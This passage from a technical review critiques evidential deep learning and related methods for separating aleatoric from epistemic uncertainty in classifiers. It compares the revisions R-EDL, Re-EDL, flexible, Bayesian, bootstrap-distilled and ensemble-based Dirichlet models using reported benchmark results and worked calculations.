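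The images also make some correlation unavoidable. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so a network has less chance to learn about the ambiguous ones, which are therefore high in both kinds of uncertainty. To estimate the size of this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the entropy of extra human labels with the models' epistemic uncertainty under a related decomposition and got at most 0.45. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 are a fault of the decomposition.

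de Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone cannot prove failure. If the true uncertainties are correlated across a set of images, accurate estimates of them will be correlated too. This is right in principle, and the figure of 0.45 does not fully answer it. Measurement error in either quantity lowers a rank correlation, so a noisy epistemic estimate would make the unavoidable part look smaller than it is.

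In the benchmark, the best second-order method for detecting corrupted ImageNet images was a "shallow ensemble", a single network with several output layers. That result used the best of fourteen ways to turn the network's predictions into a score. With mutual information, the theoretically recommended score for this task, the shallow ensemble did no better than an ordinary softmax network.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of a softmax network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how spread out the features are. The distance score detected corrupted images best and was almost unrelated to disagreement between human annotators. However, it was fitted, following its designers' procedure, to corruptions of the same severity as those in the test,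 and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity. Even so, these two scores came closer to separating the types of uncertainty than any split of a single second-order distribution.

### Changing one cause at a time

A more direct test changes either the label noise or the amount of training data and checks which estimate moves. De Jong and colleagues ran both versions. In one, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. In the other, they kept all the data and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The true uncertainties are unknown, so they used the loss of accuracy as a stand-in, since it should reflect the one cause being changed.

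They then correlated each estimate with the loss of accuracy across the settings. The table shows the results for ensembles, with expected entropy and mutual information as the estimates.

| Estimate and cause | Ideal | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Epistemic, shortage of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
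| Aleatoric, shortage of data | 0 | −0.90 | above 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Epistemic, label noise | 0 | 0.31 | above 0.9 | 0.02 |

*Correlation with the loss of accuracy. The last two ImageNet values are absolute values.*

The ImageNet ensemble's mutual information is close to ideal because it tracks the amount of data and not the label noise. This is the best evidence in these studies that an epistemic estimate can work as intended. The expected entropy does not work as an aleatoric estimate, because it tracks the amount of data almost as closely as it tracks the noise.

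On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, while Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The training schedule probably explains the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained longer on smaller sets to prevent underfitting, using a hundred times as many epochs for the 1% subset as for the full data. Networks trained that long on 500 images can memorise the labels and become very confident, which lowers the entropy. The estimate therefore depends on the length of training as well as the noise in the labels.

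Pretraining made separation much worse. When three networks started from the same pretrained weights, their epistemic uncertainty was very small, and the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both responded strongly to both causes of uncertainty. Toure and Stephens reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian networks. Their approximation to mutual information was less sensitive to added label noise than exact mutual information when they trained the whole network, but both measures became much less reliable when they reused pretrained features. This matters because many image classifiers start from pretrained weights.

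The ImageNet networks of Mucsányi and colleagues were also pretrained, which may have raised the correlations they found. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, since their CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues describe as trained from scratch, had even higher correlations.

The correlations used in these tests ignore the size of a change, so an aleatoric estimate that rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.51 nats as data was removed would look as bad as one that doubled. The results are also averages over a whole test set, and De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages would not guarantee correct estimates for individual images.

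Their main comparison covers ensembles and three methods that randomise a single network, but no evidential or distilled networks. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence on these. They trained four evidential methods on different amounts of data, and the methods' uncertainty scores did not respond to the amount, although they should have. The bootstrap student's score did respond, but Shen and colleagues did not vary the label noise, so we don't know whether the score would wrongly respond to that too.

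### Choosing examples to label

Active learning starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly adds labels for the inputs expected to improve the model most. Epistemic uncertainty seems suited to choosing these inputs because it excludes noise, which new labels cannot reduce. Hofman and colleagues tested active learning on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. A softmax network's accuracy, averaged over the rounds, was 79.4% when the new images were chosen at random and 81.5% with margin sampling, which picks the images whose two most probable classes are closest in probability.

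Choosing images by epistemic uncertainty gave an accuracy of 84.3% for an ensemble, 79.5% for a Posterior Network and 62.2% for an evidential network. Most of the ensemble's lead came from being a better classifier, since even with random images it matched the softmax network with margin sampling. The evidential network's result likewise reflects how well it classifies more than which images it chose. It barely learned to classify a tabular dataset of handwritten letters with 26 classes, where its average accuracy was only 17.7%.

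Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in most cases. On another table, with five classes, an ensemble averaged 85.7% when choosing by total uncertainty and 78.3% by epistemic uncertainty. The softmax network, choosing at random, reached 87.5% on the same table. Bickford Smith and colleagues had found mutual information better than total entropy, so which score works better evidently depends on the data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty helps by directing attention to the boundaries between classes.

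### What each method costs

The case for evidential and distilled networks is partly about computation:

| Method | Networks to train | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 1 | 1 pass |
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | 1 pass |
| Posterior Network | 1, plus a density model per class | 1 pass, plus the densities |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 passes |
| Distilled student | The ensemble, plus 1 | 1 pass |

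Hofman and colleagues report that training on ImageNet took roughly 3 hours for a single model and roughly 25 for an ensemble-based one, and that training on CIFAR-10 took about half an hour and five hours. Evidential deep learning avoids this extra training, but so does a softmax network. The evidential network also tends to be less accurate. In Ray's comparison, it classified 82.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, five points less than the softmax network. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 19 points on average, compared with 2 for the softmax network.

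A distilled student needs no more compute to make a prediction than a softmax network, but training it takes more compute than training the ensemble. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks to teach each of their two ensemble students. At half an hour per network, that would take about 50 hours for CIFAR-10. Malinin and colleagues had seen no clear gain from more than twenty teachers, but the bootstrap student benefited from larger numbers, especially on CIFAR-100. The extra training is worthwhile for a system that will make many predictions or has to respond quickly, but much less so for one that the developer retrains every week.

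Substitutes for an ensemble that need less compute have given inconsistent results. The shallow ensemble needs only one pass through the main network and did well on corrupted ImageNet images. A related design, with several output sections on a shared network, did no better than chance on far CIFAR-10 images in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.498. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which trains one network and fits a density to its features, scored 0.935 on those images, against 0.928 for the ensemble of ten, but on near ImageNet images it scored 0.681, almost a tenth below the plain softmax network.

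## Revised methods and what they repair

An epistemic score should fall as the training set grows, not depend on a hand-chosen number, and stay the same when only the label noise changes. When the original evidential loss is fully minimized, the resulting score meets none of these requirements. Some researchers have revised the output distribution or the loss while still training one network on class labels. Others have gone back to training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

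### A smaller prior weight and a shorter loss

Chen and colleagues proposed two revisions, R-EDL and Re-EDL. Both replace the 1 that evidential deep learning adds to each class's evidence with an adjustable number w:

αₖ = eₖ + w, and vacuity = K·w / α₀

The predicted probabilities depend mostly on the amount of evidence when w is large, and mostly on how the evidence divides among the classes when w is small. In the earlier example with a hundred classes, setting w to 0.1 raises the favoured class's probability from 0.51 to 0.91.

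R-EDL also drops the variance term from the loss. Re-EDL drops the KL penalty as well, leaving the squared error of the mean prediction:

loss = Σ (yₖ − αₖ/α₀)²

| Method | Accuracy | OOD score, SVHN | OOD score, six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential | 88.5 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1 | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 92.6 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| Ensemble of five Re-EDL networks | 92.8 | 92.6 | 88.4 |

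*CIFAR-10, in per cent. The OOD scores are areas under the precision–recall curve.*

Re-EDL's narrow lead over the ordinary ensemble may be partly due to the choice of score. Chen and colleagues scored the ensemble by its highest predicted probability, which does not measure disagreement between its members.

In Re-EDL, changing w only changes the units of evidence. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by w shows that the mean prediction and the vacuity depend only on the ratios eₖ/w. A network with w = 0.1 and 100 units of evidence therefore gives the same answer as one with w = 1 and 1,000 units. A smaller w can still help training, because the network needs smaller logits to reach a confident prediction. But the evidence still isn't a count of anything, and users have to tune w. Chen and colleagues chose 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST by trying ten values on validation data.

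Dropping the variance term removes the pressure towards unlimited evidence on ambiguous inputs, but it leaves the amount of evidence undetermined, which is the weakness of inner losses described earlier. For example, if an input has the first of two labels 70% of the time and w = 0.8, the vacuity could be anything from almost 0 to 0.6.

Chen and colleagues found that Re-EDL produced an average of 861 units of evidence for CIFAR-10 test images and 302 for OOD images. This difference is useful for detection, but 302 units correspond to a vacuity of 0.026, which wrongly suggests that there is almost no uncertainty about the unfamiliar images.

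Chen and colleagues judge their revisions by classification and detection. In one set of experiments, they trained on 1, 5 and 20 images per class but do not report the average uncertainty for each training set size. Their noise experiments altered the test images, not the training labels. R-EDL beat Re-EDL at all eight noise levels, both in accuracy and in detecting the noisy images, so the KL penalty was useful there even though Chen and colleagues consider it nonessential.

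They also kept ordinary losses and replaced only the softmax with the evidential formula for probabilities, which improved OOD detection by more than four points. Re-EDL's loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so the method is in effect an ordinary classifier with a different final function. That change of function may be enough to produce the detection results.

### A distribution with several peaks

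Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, blame the Dirichlet itself. Their network outputs a "flexible Dirichlet", which has the usual parameters αₖ, a probability pₖ for each class, and a number τ. To draw from it, pick a class at random with the probabilities pₖ, add τ to that class's parameter, and draw from the resulting Dirichlet. The distribution is therefore a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, with mean

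mₖ = (αₖ + τ·pₖ) / (α₀ + τ)

With α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 9 and p = (0.5, 0.5, 0), half of the draws come from Dir(10,1,1) and half from Dir(1,10,1). The answer is probably class 1 or class 2, and the two are equally likely. The variances of the three class probabilities sum to 0.304. An ordinary Dirichlet with the same mean and total, Dir(5.5, 5.5, 1), has a single peak between the two classes and a summed variance of 0.044.

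The loss is the squared error averaged over this distribution, plus Σ(yₖ − pₖ)², which trains the pₖ to match the labels. It has no KL penalty. All the quantities have closed forms, so prediction still takes one pass and is only 1.3% slower than in the original evidential network.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
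| Original evidential | 83.6 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 70.1 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Flexible evidential | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 80.6 |

*In per cent. The columns named after OOD images give the area under the precision–recall curve.*

Yoon and Kim prove that the mixture reduces to an ordinary Dirichlet when τ = 1 and pₖ = αₖ/α₀, so testing this restricted version shows how much of the gain comes from the extra flexibility. They tested it on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear handwritten digits with ambiguous ones. It scored 97.9 at detecting pictures of clothing, compared with 92.2 for the original evidential network and 99.8 for the full method. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, which include an exponential evidence function and spectral normalisation, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input.

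Yoon and Kim checked whether epistemic uncertainty falls with more data by training on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and measuring the average uncertainty on a fixed test set. It fell steadily for the flexible network but showed no consistent trend for the original evidential network or a density-based variant.

This decline is encouraging, but the loss does not explain it, because a point mass still minimises the loss at every sample size. The choice of measure may explain part of it. Summed variance falls as predictions become more confident, even at the same total concentration (0.038 for Dir(6,6) but 0.012 for Dir(11,1)). Larger training sets make predictions on test images more confident, so summed variance would fall somewhat even if the total concentration did not change. Shen and colleagues had used mutual information, which hardly depends on the mean and would be a better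 test of the flexible network.

The method has no λ to tune, but Yoon and Kim concede that it still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty and does not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Their treatment of ambiguous digits has a more basic problem. They want epistemic uncertainty to be higher for ambiguous familiar digits than for clear ones, and highest for unfamiliar images. The flexible network produces this order. But if the training set contains many ambiguous digits, the network can learn how their labels vary, and its epistemic uncertainty about them should then be about as low as for clear digits.

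Yoon and Kim give the example of a 9 that resembles a 7, for which the flexible network outputs one peak near "7" and another near "9". If the labels for such digits are split, the right output is one narrow peak in between, as in a reverse-KL Prior Network. They did not test the effect of adding label noise while keeping everything else fixed.

### A Bayesian version with a schedule

Liu and colleagues restore the KL penalty on all the evidence and replace two fixed settings with formulas. The total prior weight W, which was K in the original method, now depends on the total evidence E:

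W = (K + C·K·E) / (1 + K·E)

They set C to 0.5. With ten classes, W falls from 10 with no evidence to 1.36 after one unit and 0.51 after a hundred. The prior and the vacuity W/(E + W) therefore fade quickly. One unit of evidence lowers the vacuity to 0.58, compared with 0.91 in the original method.

The number of times each label counts, τ = 1/λ, also changes during training. It equals 100 divided by the running sum of the average total concentrations, with a minimum of 1. The sum must pass 100 before the 200 training epochs end, and probably does so much earlier, after which λ is 1.

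At that setting, the best output has exactly one unit of evidence for every familiar input, regardless of the training set's size. The amount doesn't depend on label noise either, which is an advantage over the original penalty. But even the clearest image would get a probability of only 0.48 for the right class. The trained networks were 90% accurate, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by less than five points on average, so they must have been far from this optimum, unless the code uses a different schedule.

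On CIFAR-10, with vacuity as the score, the method detected SVHN images better than R-EDL (92.6 against 85.0) and CIFAR-100 images slightly worse (85.4 against 87.7). Its results varied by five or six points between runs, so neither difference is reliable. With the highest predicted probability as the score, the full method reached 93.6 on SVHN in the test of individual components but averaged 89.3 over five runs.

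Liu and colleagues, who call this uncertainty distributional and not epistemic, did not vary the size of the training set or the label noise.

### Evidential language models

Evidential training also works on language models that answer multiple-choice questions, with one class for each option. But after McNamara corrected the option counts, IB-EDL barely distinguished the easier ARC questions from familiar ones.

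That is a detection result, so it does not show how vacuity would change with more training questions or with errors in the answer key. Counting evidence is also harder to apply to a language model, which learned most of what it knows before the evidential training began. Even if the evidence tracked the number of training questions perfectly, that number would be a poor guide to the model's knowledge.

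### Distilling networks trained on different subsets

Shen and colleagues locate the fault in the use of a single set of weights. If only one network is possible, there is no variation for a second-order distribution to describe, and the loss has to invent a target. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, creates the variation by resampling the data:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training images.
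2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, using the distillation loss and falling temperature of Malinin and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10, the student's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the evidential methods. Shen and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the student's mutual information would vanish for large networks. They also assume that with more data, the classifiers' predictions come to agree on familiar images but still differ on unfamiliar ones.

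The spread that resampling gives depends on the subset size. Suppose someone tosses a coin N times and computes the share of heads in many random subsets, each with 80% of the tosses. Any two subsets have most of their tosses in common, so the standard deviation of the shares is only half what it would be across fresh samples of N tosses. Subsets of 50% would give the right standard deviation, and subsets of 90% would give a third of it. The subset size is therefore an arbitrary setting, like λ, but it is less harmful because the variance still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For image classifiers, how far resampling understates or overstates the spread is unknown, because their random starting weights add further variation.

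The same example suggests how the method should respond to label noise. The variance of the shares is θ(1 − θ)/(4N), where θ is the probability of heads, so a fair coin's variance is about 25 times that of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Mutual information is approximately half the sum of each variance divided by its mean, or 1/(8N) for both coins. As long as both outcomes appear often, label noise therefore affects the variance but has little effect on mutual information. Shen and colleagues did not test whether this holds for their student.

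The student needs only one pass per prediction, but someone has to train the hundred classifiers first.

### Fitting a Dirichlet without a student

*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* also starts from ordinary classifiers, which differ only in their random starting weights. For each new input, it computes the mean m̂ₖ and the variance vₖ of the members' probabilities for every class. A Dirichlet with those values would have

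α₀ = m̂ₖ(1 − m̂ₖ)/vₖ − 1

The method estimates α₀ separately for each class, averages the estimates, leaving out any that are infinite or negative, and sets αₖ = m̂ₖ·α₀. The concentration comes entirely from the disagreement between the networks, without a λ or an evidence function. But every network has to run on every input, so the method no longer needs only a single pass. A developer could restore the single pass by training a student on the fitted Dirichlets, much as Ryabinin and colleagues did with their proxy targets.

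The averaging step can fail badly when there are many unlikely classes. Suppose there are ten classes and two networks. One network splits nearly all its probability 80:20 between the first two classes, and the other splits it 20:80. The first gives each remaining class 0.0001, and the second gives each 0.0002. The first two classes each imply an α₀ of about 0.4, but the other eight each imply about 30,000. The average is about 24,000, so the fitted Dirichlet is almost a point mass and no longer reflects the networks' disagreement. The optional maximum-likelihood step would repair much of this, although it has its own bias towards unlikely classes.

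The study also gives reasons to avoid both evidential training and reliance on one ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, an evidential network trained without a gradual increase in the KL penalty fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance, while its average α₀ rose to about ten million. Its calibration gap was 0.25 points, compared with 7.5 for a successful run, because it gave every class a probability of about 1% and was right about 1% of the time. Separately, 50 ordinary classifiers were trained on the same medical data with different random starting weights. The share of cases each could answer at a 10% error rate ranged from 56% to 69%, depending only on those weights.

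Its three experiments cover calibration, the choice of estimator and selective classification, so they do not test how training-set size or label noise affects epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Falls with more data? | Free of arbitrary settings? | Unaffected by label noise? | One pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-EDL | Not tested | No: prior weight | Not tested | Yes |
| Flexible evidential | Yes, by summed variance | No: external regularisation | Not tested; higher on ambiguous digits | Yes |
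| Bayesian version | No, at the optimum | No: two constants | Yes, at the optimum | Yes |
| Bootstrap distillation | Yes, by mutual information | No: subset size | Not tested | Yes |
| Ensemble-based Dirichlet | Not tested | Mostly | Not tested | No |

*"At the optimum" refers to calculations from the loss, which the experiments did not check.*

### Evidential uncertainty as a heuristic

Another response to the criticism is to treat the output as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a measurement of it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) take this view in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* and attribute it to Meinert and colleagues. They accept that the optimum of an evidential loss has the wrong spread, but argue that a network trained with some regularisation and stopped early can still provide a reasonable proxy.

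They apply this to search engines, which learn from clicks. People click on a result partly because it is relevant and partly because it is near the top of the page. A standard model therefore multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(user finds the item attractive)

Clicks alone often cannot separate the two factors, because a click rate of 0.2 could mean 0.5 × 0.4 or 0.2 × 1. Existing methods usually pick one explanation, whereas Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis predict a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet with two classes) for each factor. They train these distributions to maximise the average likelihood of all the clicks, and prove that a point mass at the best single explanation achieves the maximum. To discourage such point masses, they propose adding λ times the entropy of the distributions to the objective.

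This objective is better founded than they suggest, because it scores the whole dataset at once and includes the entropy term only once, not for every click. For a single coin with many tosses and λ < 1, the resulting variance is λ/(1 − λ) times the Bayesian variance. It therefore shrinks as data accumulate, as it should, and λ = 0.5 gives exactly the Bayesian width. In the full click model, the entropy term gives different weights to positions and items, so λ = 0.5 may not give the Bayesian width.

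Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis used no entropy term in their main comparisons, so the widths depended on the starting values and the length of training. They simulated clicks on two public search datasets, so they knew the true probabilities. Even if its widths were wrong, the model with distributions predicted held-out clicks better than the one with single values. It also needed only about 100 epochs, while the other had not converged after 1,200. They suspect that starting from nearly flat distributions helped.

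The evidence about the widths is weaker because it comes from inspecting plots of the five position probabilities. With the best training procedure, the distributions lay around the true values. With a simpler gradient estimator, they were also fairly narrow but consistently too low. Someone working with real clicks would not know the true values, so they could not tell from the width alone whether the distributions were too low.

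Defenders of evidential methods can fairly reply that the proofs of failure apply to an optimum that trained networks rarely reach. They can also point to low computational demands and good detection results, and Shen and colleagues themselves accept that evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs efficiently. But if the uncertainty stays useful only because training stops early, the stopping time becomes another setting that controls it, as it did in the simulations of Jürgens and colleagues.

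A heuristic also has to outperform simpler alternatives. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the original evidential method did not outperform an ordinary softmax network. Re-EDL and the flexible version might do better, but their published gains are mostly over other evidential methods.
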